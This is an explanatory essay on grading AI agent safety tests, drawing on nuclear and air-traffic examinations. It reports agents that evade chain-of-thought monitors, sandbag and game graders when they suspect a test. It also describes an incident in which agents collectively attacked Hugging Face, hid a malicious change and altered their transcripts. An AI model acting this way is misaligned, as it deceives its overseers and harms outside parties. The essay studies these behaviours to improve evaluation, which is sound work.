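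*Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the card's description of two kinds of test. In one, OpenAI did not interfere with the model's signals to the monitor. In the other, it directly encouraged the model to evade monitoring, and found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes evade internal monitors during assigned sabotage tasks.

OpenAI says its concern about evasion is based largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results therefore show that Astra can conceal its reasons when told to, but not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

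Future model designs could make this problem more urgent. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation without written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts who worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning was completely opaque.

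When monitorability is lower, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence that a false report was innocent. Suppose 100 runs contain a false report, 30 of them deliberate, and an agent that reports falsely by accident never writes anything incriminating. All 70 accidental runs then have a clean chain of thought, and the lower the monitorability, the more of the 30 deliberate runs have one too.

| | Reasoning reveals 80% of deliberate reports | Reasoning reveals 40% |
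|---|---|---|
| Deliberate reports revealed | 24 | 12 |
| Runs with nothing incriminating | 76 | 88 |
| Deliberate reports among those runs | 6 (8%) | 18 (20%) |

An evaluator who treated silence as proof of an honest mistake would be wrong about 6 runs with the first agent and 18 with the second. The second agent would also have half as many revealed cases, which could look like an improvement in honesty.

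### Changing the scenario to separate explanations

Chen and colleagues established the cause of an answer by changing the question. An evaluator can similarly change a run in ways that would alter the agent's behavior if one explanation were true, but not if the others were.

| Change to the migration | If the cause is error | If it is misunderstanding | If it is intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number of mismatches on a separate line | Fewer false reports | Little change | Little change |
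| Explain that the limit is three records, not 3% | Little change | Fewer false reports | Little change |
| Tell the agent that a justified stop counts as finishing the job | Little change | Little change | Fewer false reports |

Suppose the evaluator runs each version 50 times. The agent makes a false report in 20 runs of the original, 19 with the clearer count, 18 with the clearer limit and 3 when stopping counts as finishing. Most of the false reports therefore depend on the incentive to finish.

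That is evidence of intent but not proof, because an agent rewarded for finishing might check less carefully. The evaluator can test for this by combining the change with the question about belief. If copies of the agent usually say the batch failed when asked just before they report a pass, carelessness is a poor explanation.

Even then, the evaluator has learned about the agent rather than about any one run. The agent made three false reports in 50 runs without the incentive, so perhaps three of the original 20 would have occurred without it too, but the counts don't show which three. A rule that requires a verdict on intent for each run needs more evidence than this experiment provides.

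A change can also have effects the evaluator did not intend. For example, explaining the limit draws attention to the check and may suggest to the agent that someone is watching, so it is worth trying several wordings of each change.

### Reading internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small program meant to detect a property such as deception from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using examples they have labelled honest or deceptive.

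*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on the model Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the tests. The researchers still considered the probe insufficient as a robust defence.

False alarms are one reason for caution. If 10 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with these rates would flag about 10 deceptive responses and 100 honest ones. The false alarm rate could also be higher in agents' work than in ordinary chat. For example, an agent that honestly investigates fraud processes a lot of text about deception, and a probe might respond to that topic.

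Detection performance also depends on the kind of lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collected 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. The detection methods it tested systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone could not show that the model had lied, which is where an evaluator most needs a probe.

Measuring a probe's errors requires ground truth about deception, which the evaluator lacks. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and label the result, but the model's internal activity may differ when it lies for its own ends. A probe's sensitivity and specificity on instructed lies may not apply to other lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples they would need to evaluate detectors. An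 outside evaluator also usually can't use a probe unless the developer gives access to the model's internals.

### Evaluation awareness

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it can affect every kind of evidence described so far, including the agent's actions.

Nuclear applicants always know they are being examined, and the NRC acknowledges that they expect something to happen. The examiners hide only what will happen. Each scenario must be new or significantly modified so that applicants do not recognise it, and scenario writers vary the early events. For example, a small steam generator tube leak should not always lead to a rupture.

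This works for a test of skill, because knowing that a fault is coming does not tell an operator how to deal with it. It works less well for a test of honesty, because an agent that behaves well only under observation just needs to recognise that it is being tested, even if it doesn't recognise the particular scenario.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an early measurement of how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and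 experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

By 2026, OpenAI was also tracking a broader behaviour called metagaming. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the verbalised form as reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Metagaming counts as "oversight gaming" only if the model acts on this reasoning in a way that would undermine what the result is supposed to mean. An agent that wonders whether a grader will check its formatting is metagaming, but it is gaming oversight if it stops a migration only because it suspects a test of honesty. In a separate article, OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay legible in the chain of thought, so a count of verbalised cases can miss some.

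OpenAI tested Astra on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of security exercises, and planted a second answer in the surrounding test software, where an agent could take it without solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the planted answer in most runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs. That does not prove that Astra would otherwise have taken the answer, since an agent can think about grading and still behave well for other reasons. But Astra may have left the answer alone because it thought it was being graded, or because it would not have cheated in any case.

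On 9 September, OpenAI updated the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take into account the findings on evaluation awareness.

A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, *f*ₐ its failure rate in those runs and *f*ᵤ its failure rate in the others. The evaluator observes

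observed failure rate = *a* × *f*ₐ + (1 − *a*) × *f*ᵤ

Suppose the agent recognises the test in 80% of runs and never fails in them. If the observed failure rate is 2%, the agent fails in 10% of the remaining runs. If it never suspects a test in deployment, and the situations are otherwise similar, it will fail five times as often as it did in the evaluation. If it recognises every test, the results provide no information about *f*ᵤ.

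The evaluator can create versions of the scenario with more and fewer signs of a test. If the failure rate rises as the signs disappear, a low rate in the original version is poor evidence about deployment. This check is better than discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test, because an agent may recognise a test without writing it down, and the remaining runs may contain easier scenarios.

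### Inferring motive from the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to establish why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

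AI models did most of the analysis because the transcripts were too long for people to read. The models tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
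| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the system they had to attack in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR often found these two motives hard to tell apart and did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

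#### A false belief behind the actions

The investigation's best evidence about motive is that many of the agents held a false belief about how they would be scored. Their tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and they had found another way to produce the correct answers. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by a forbidden method. According to METR, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

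The agents spent days trying to learn about the scorer. This would be hard to explain from how the scorer really worked alone, but it makes sense given their false belief about it. Their reasoning, messages and actions all fit this explanation, so it is much stronger than one based on a single sentence in a chain of thought.

#### Misunderstanding or knowing violation

The agents coordinated on too large a scale for a simple error to be likely. There is more evidence for a misunderstanding, because agents received requests from one another and may have taken them as instructions. One researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

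METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their own or other agents' conduct as unintended, and found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." For an agent like this one, the better explanation is that it knew it was breaking the rules. METR checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it cannot say what share of the 700 agents knew.

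The evidence on deception is more mixed. Agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks, but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. One agent did, however, give a malicious file change a false, harmless-sounding description. The AI model that summarised this incident did not make the deception clear. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

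#### Weaknesses in the evidence

The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It noticed no lies in their analysis but could not rule them out.

Agents had also experimented with falsifying their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. The alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect.

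METR also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents or test it in changed scenarios, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants a full inquiry to establish, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. The August investigation did not cover that question, and records alone are unlikely to answer it. An evaluator should therefore keep a secured copy of any model involved in a serious failure, along with the starting state of its runs.

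### Two policies for the verdict

Evaluators can define failure by the agent's action alone and use evidence about its inner state only to explain the action, or they can use that evidence to decide whether the agent failed.

The best argument for judging only the action is that it keeps the verdict checkable and the chain of thought useful as evidence. Graders can check whether an agent reported a pass after four mismatches, but they may disagree about whether it meant to deceive. If evaluators fail agents for incriminating chains of thought, a developer who trains or selects agents to pass will favour those that write nothing incriminating. Those agents may be no safer, and evaluators will have lost a way to find out why agents fail.

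The best argument for letting inner evidence decide is that a test covers only a few situations, and an agent's reasons help predict what it will do in others. Suppose two agents stop the migration correctly in every run, but one repeatedly reasons that it would have continued if nobody were checking. Both would pass under a rule based only on actions. Sandbagging is even harder to judge by actions, because a weak agent and a strong agent that is hiding its ability can give the same wrong answers. An evaluator who ignored the difference between them could certify a dangerous agent as harmless.

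Evaluators can narrow the disagreement by rewriting some rules in terms of behaviour. For example, they can replace a rule against deception with a rule against reporting a pass after receiving a result that shows a failure. To test for sandbagging, they can compare the agent's scores with and without a warning that a high score will lead to restrictions. A large, repeatable drop in scores with the warning counts as a failure of the agent, although no single wrong answer does.

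In the remaining cases, the agent's action should decide whether a run fails, and evidence about the agent's internal state should never excuse a failure. That evidence is too easy to get wrong, and an agent could pass by giving an innocent explanation. But strong evidence of bad intent should be able to change a pass to an inconclusive result.

| | No strong evidence of intent | Strong evidence of intent |
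|---|---|---|
| The action breaks the rule | Fail | Fail, and look for the same motive in other scenarios |
| The action follows the rule | Pass | Inconclusive until further tests |

The evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as strong evidence, for example that the agent's chain of thought and its behavior in a changed scenario point to the same motive. This compromise still gives developers some reason to prefer agents whose reasoning doesn't reveal their motives. Evaluators can reduce this incentive by reporting how often each agent's chain of thought reveals misconduct in tests with known misconduct, so that an agent gets no credit for a clean record if its reasoning rarely reveals anything.

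## Grading the runs and stating a failure rate

After the runs, graders apply the failure rule to each record, and the evaluator combines their verdicts into a rate. Choices at both steps can change the rate severalfold, so the evaluator should write them down before the test, as the NRC does for operator examinations.

### How the NRC grades a simulator test

The NRC counts an applicant's action, inaction or statement as a performance deficiency if it falls short of an established standard, such as a plant procedure. In a simulator test, examiners grade each deficiency by its consequences.

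| Deficiency | What it covers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Failing a critical task | 3 |
| Significant | Causing an avoidable reactor shutdown, an unplanned power change of more than 10%, or certain emergencies | 2 |
| Other | Any other shortfall | 1 |

Each skill, such as taking manual control, starts at 3, and examiners deduct points from there. They then take a weighted average of the skills in each broader competency. An applicant normally passes with an average above 1.8 in every competency and no more than one critical deficiency. Examiners grade communication more leniently and deduct nothing for a first error.

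A reactor operator's score for the competency of operating controls is an average of three skill scores with almost equal weights. Suppose an applicant fails one critical task by not taking manual control. The score for that skill drops to 0 and the average to about 2.0, which is still a pass. If the applicant also makes one ordinary error in either of the other skills, the average drops to about 1.7, and the applicant fails.

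An applicant who completes every critical task can still fail by making four ordinary errors spread across these skills. In a test of a single task, an applicant can fail despite completing every critical step if their answers to follow-up questions show a severe lack of understanding.

Before using the override for errors with serious safety consequences, the NRC may ask the plant's owner for more evidence, such as data from an extra simulator scenario or an analysis of how much radioactivity the error could have released. Examiners can also use the override in an applicant's favor, by recommending a pass for someone who made several errors that had little or no effect on safety.

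### Late corrections and self-made dangers

The NRC allows an applicant to correct a missed step in a single task, but not to restart the task. The applicant must report the mistake as the plant's rules require and get permission to perform the step. The examiner then asks about the error before deciding on a grade. In a simulator scenario, the boundary condition determines whether a late action counts. A crew that hesitates but isolates the ruptured generator before the limit has completed the task.

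An applicant whose own error created a challenge to plant safety gets no credit for recovering from it. Examiners meet immediately after the scenario to look for such errors, and they count each one as a new critical task that the applicant failed. If an error would put the plant into an emergency that the scenario did not include, the NRC bases the grade on the class of emergency.

| Emergency that the error would cause | Deficiency |
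|---|---|
| General emergency | Critical |
| Site area emergency involving more than one barrier against a radioactive release | Critical |
| Any other site area emergency, or an alert | Significant |
| Unusual event | Other |

The two rules are consistent. An applicant who corrects an omission in time has prevented the harm the task was meant to prevent. Escaping a danger the applicant created shows skill at recovering, but the same error could end worse next time, for example if a backup pump is out of service.

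The same distinction applies to agents. In the data migration, an agent that overlooks three mismatches but stops the job before the switch to the new database should pass. An agent that deletes the old database and then restores it from a backup should fail, because on another day there might be no backup. *AeroCopilotBench* likewise fails a model that breaks a safety constraint and then undoes the damage.

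An evaluator who adds failures after a run could fit the definition of failure to the results. The NRC limits this risk by applying the same criteria to tasks added afterward as to those chosen in advance. An agent evaluator can also do this, and can hide the agent's identity from the people who decide whether an unexpected act meets the criteria. The report should count failures added after the run separately, so that readers can exclude them.

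### What an agent test should copy

Evaluators should copy the separation of critical failures from lesser ones, the rule on self-made dangers, and the rule that holds an applicant responsible for an error that a colleague corrected. If a safeguard or supervisor blocks an agent's command, the grader should record what the command would have done.

The NRC's documentation is worth copying too. For a deficiency that contributes to a failure, the examiner records the incorrect action, its possible consequences, the correct action and a reference that supports it. A second person reviews the recommendation, and both must sign.

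But allowing one critical deficiency is better suited to deciding whether a person passes than to estimating how reliable an agent is. An agent that misses 10% of its critical tasks would satisfy this rule in 92% of tests with five critical tasks, by missing at most one. Examiners have time for only a few scenarios with each applicant, but an evaluator can run an agent hundreds of times and report how often it misses each critical task. The points are also a poor fit, because averaging them could let good communication offset a dangerous mistake in the reported score.

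Hiding severity grades from the grader is useful. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a software benchmark, gave agents 60 engineering tasks with 1,287 grading criteria, of which only the 374 most severe can fail an attempt. A language model judges every criterion without knowing its severity, and a program applies the severities afterwards. The grader therefore can't soften a verdict to keep an attempt from failing, and anyone with the verdicts can recalculate the results under a different rule.

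### Air traffic control agents and a human assessor

Grading can also rely more on examiners' judgement. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the first course for trainee controllers at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, into what they call Machine Basic Training. The original course has to meet requirements set by the UK regulator.

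The human course covers six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors. The researchers left out communication because the agents send instructions through software rather than by radio. They have also left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after mistakes, until they can work out what these mean for a machine.

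An agent controls simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor watches each one, grades every competency on a four-level scale and writes down the evidence. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. Small, isolated errors rarely lead to failure, but a pattern of errors or a flaw in technique may. The agent must be satisfactory in every assessed competency to pass.

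Carvell and colleagues tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules based on expert interviews and training materials, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient routes.

| Agent and test date | Judged satisfactory in | Judged unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
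| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed, but Hawk improved after its developers acted on the assessor's comments. In January it let aircraft leave the sector at the wrong height, but in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. If both rounds used the same three exercises, some of this improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

The safety grades depended on a strict definition of failure. Controllers on the course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and neither agent broke this minimum. Controllers must also give instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instructions followed. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and did not ensure separation in six cases. Under a rule based only on the distances between aircraft, neither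 agent would have had a safety failure.

### Agreement between instructors

To find out how consistently instructors grade, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour scenarios, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each one independently. The average rank correlation between instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, and Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Both equal 1 when everyone ranks the scenarios identically. Randomly shuffled grades produced much lower figures, so the agreement was not due to chance. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people.

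The average correlation adds no evidence beyond *W*, because if *m* instructors rank every scenario without ties, it equals (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1). With seven instructors and a *W* of 0.64, that gives 0.58, almost exactly the figure reported.

Two instructors can rank runs in the same order and still disagree about which should pass, because one may be stricter than the other. The researchers also calculated a measure that accounts for strictness and report a similar result. The final verdict decides whether an agent passes, but they did not measure how often two assessors would agree on it.

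Averaging grades from more instructors would make the result more reliable. If one instructor's grade has a reliability of about 0.59, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* instructors' grades a reliability of 0.59*k*/(1 + 0.59(*k* − 1)), which is 0.74 for two instructors and 0.81 for three. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it can't correct for a mistaken belief that all the instructors share.

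### Holistic judgement and checklists

The best argument for holistic judgement is that an expert can recognise a danger nobody listed. An assessor can also distinguish one slip from a flawed technique, even when both break the same rule. The comments on Hawk showed its developers what to change.

The best argument for checklists is that other people can repeat the grading. In the study of anaesthesiologists described earlier, raters scored separate actions more consistently than overall competence. A checklist also lets a developer who disputes a verdict point to one criterion and the evidence for it, which is harder when an assessor has made a single overall judgement.

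But a checklist can treat trivial and serious errors alike. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, each in a workspace of messy files. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that suits every guest and name the files that support its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agent did not name the required files, so they got the same grade as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant.

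Failing a safety criterion isn't necessarily dangerous. In one task, the agent's plan has to ensure that someone collects a child from school. The agent failed this criterion in 422 of 531 attempts, but an answer that never mentioned the child would also fail. The researchers found that an answer that omitted the relevant information would also fail most of the other frequently failed safety criteria in the tasks they plan to release. A high failure rate on such criteria may therefore reflect incomplete answers more than harmful actions.

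Requiring a run to meet every criterion also means that a single grading mistake can fail a perfect run. Suppose a language-model judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an agent has met. If its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 15% of perfect runs graded on eight criteria. In the study by Koc and colleagues, the judge agreed with human graders on 250 of 278 individual criteria, but the researchers did not have people grade whole runs. When the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

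For a safety test, a short checklist of critical actions should determine the verdict, and an expert should read a sample of the runs for dangers the checklist doesn't cover. The evaluator can then turn the expert's findings into new criteria for the next test. The stricter standard in air traffic control could become such a criterion, because a simulator can replay the traffic from each instruction onward, without further instructions, and check whether any aircraft come too close.

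### Choices that change the rate

Even when graders agree about what happened in a run, the failure rate depends on how the evaluator counts that run. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 are an extreme example. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon |
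|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider these figures robust, and had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But the figures varied 24-fold depending on how the runs were treated, so readers need to know the treatment as well as the result.

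Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 40 runs out of 100, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 57% covers only the runs in which the agent did not cheat, and if it mostly cheats when it is stuck, those runs contain the easier tasks. An evaluator should count cheating as failure when measuring whether the agent can do the work, and report the 30% cheating rate when measuring whether it breaks rules.

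Discarding runs that end early raises a similar problem. Heiner and colleagues discard and repeat any attempt that reaches their five-hour limit or ends in an agent or infrastructure error. If no repeat yields a valid grade, they leave the attempt out of the pass rate. That is fair when a server fails for reasons unrelated to the agent. But if an agent freezes whenever a task becomes difficult, the pass rate will come mostly from attempts in which it didn't freeze. In a safety test, the evaluator should discard a run only if something outside the agent ended it early, and should decide this without knowing the verdict. An agent that runs out of time has failed if a critical action was still due.

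A failure rate also depends on which runs are included in the denominator. Koc and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion in 11.1 percentage points more of its runs than GPT-6 Astra. Among runs in which the agent left files to grade, the gap was 6.8 points. Runs on tasks without safety criteria count as passes, so adding such tasks would lower every model's failure rate without any change in its behaviour.

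An evaluator can also publish the share of runs that failed, the rate of errors, or both. The assessor's comments on Hawk list seven safety errors in 90 minutes of traffic across three exercises, or almost five an hour. If all seven occurred in one exercise, a third of the runs failed, and if they were spread across all three, every run did. A failure rate per run suits cases where a single error can cause harm, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that errs once in a run from one that errs throughout.

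### Inconclusive runs

Some records won't settle whether the agent failed. Suppose an evaluator has 100 runs, of which 5 failed, 85 passed and 10 are inconclusive.

| Treatment of the inconclusive runs | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 5/100 | 5% |
| Discard them | 5/90 | 5.6% |
| Count them as failures | 15/100 | 15% |

The true share of failures among these 100 runs is between 5% and 15%. The 5.6% estimate is right only if the inconclusive runs failed about as often as the others. That may be true if a full disk cut off the logs at random, but it is unlikely if dangerous actions tend to crash the logging service or if the agent can interfere with the record.

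The range from 5% to 15% does not account for how much the counts would vary by chance if the evaluator repeated the test. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 11.3% for 5 failures in 100 runs, and about 8.6% to 23.5% for 15. A cautious range for the agent's underlying failure rate is therefore 1.6% to 23.5%. Investigating the ten runs would probably narrow this range with less work than adding a few dozen new ones.

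Inconclusive runs can also make it unclear which of two agents failed more often. If a second agent failed 8 of 100 runs and had none inconclusive, its 8% failure rate would look worse than the first agent's 5.6%, which excludes ten inconclusive runs. But if at least four of those ten were failures, the first agent did worse.

In *ShellBench*, a run is unresolved if the judge finds no failed criterion but considers at least one ambiguous. Koc and colleagues count these runs as not passing, which is a cautious choice for a pass rate. But an unresolved run doesn't add to the share of runs that failed a safety criterion, so it makes the model look less capable but no less safe. A safety report should give the number of unresolved runs beside the failure rate.

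Nuclear examiners limit how much evidence can be missing. If a scenario gives an applicant no chance to show a skill, the examiners drop that skill and give the others more weight, which resembles discarding an inconclusive run. But if they drop more than one skill in a competency, or more than two overall, the NRC requires them to consult headquarters about whether the test supports a decision. They can run another scenario when events make a planned critical task invalid. An agent evaluator could similarly decide in advance to publish only the range if more than 5% of runs are inconclusive.

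### What a clean result can show

An agent that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
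|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of 300-run tests would have no failures. Thirty runs without a failure are compatible with an agent that fails almost one time in ten. Three exercises without a failure, the number in Machine Basic Training, would provide very little information about the failure rate on their own, so the assessor also has to consider how the agent handled the traffic within each exercise.

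Repeating the same scenarios weakens the bound, because runs that share a scenario also share its difficulty. The effect can be large. Across its runs in *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed all three attempts at a task about 24% of the time. Koc and colleagues found that it did so 48.8% of the time. With their figure for passing at least once in three attempts (75.1%), this implies a correlation of about 0.63 between attempts at the same task. For estimating performance on new tasks, three attempts at each of 100 tasks are then worth only about 133 independent attempts:

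300/(1 + 2 × 0.63) ≈ 133

In the worst case, repeated runs of a scenario always give the same result, so only the number of scenarios counts. An evaluator with 300 clean runs from 100 scenarios would then have an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. The same problem affects Heiner and colleagues' 180 attempts at 60 tasks. For a pass rate of 50%, they put the 95% interval at 7.3 points either side if the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. If the three attempts at each task always agreed, the interval would be about 13 points either side.

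Runs can also depend on one another when they share a system. In AISI's live-internet tests, for example, agents found accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

Besides assuming independent runs, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a fault that none of the scenarios contained or an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. It also assumes that graders catch every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles. Counting inconclusive runs as failures raises it too, to about 2.5% for 300 passes and three inconclusive runs.

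Finally, the evaluator must fix the number of runs and the version of the agent beforehand. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions 30 times each, and every version fails 5% of the time. Each version has a 21% chance of passing all 30 runs, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the developer publishes only that version's result, the 9.5% upper bound on its failure rate is misleading. A new set of runs on the chosen version would give a fair bound.

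### What a report must disclose

A reader who wants to check a failure rate, or recalculate it under another rule, needs the following:

- the failure rule, its limits and their justification, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them
- the exact version of the agent, its tools and safeguards, and how many other versions the evaluator tested
- the number of scenarios, and of runs in each
- the number of passes, failures and inconclusive runs, with critical failures listed separately
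- every discarded or repeated run, and the reason
- the treatment of cheating, timeouts, late corrections and blocked actions
- who or what graded the runs, how often graders agreed, and their measured error rates
- any failure added after the runs, and any verdict that someone overrode
- the uncertainty in the rate, and whether it allows for repeated scenarios.
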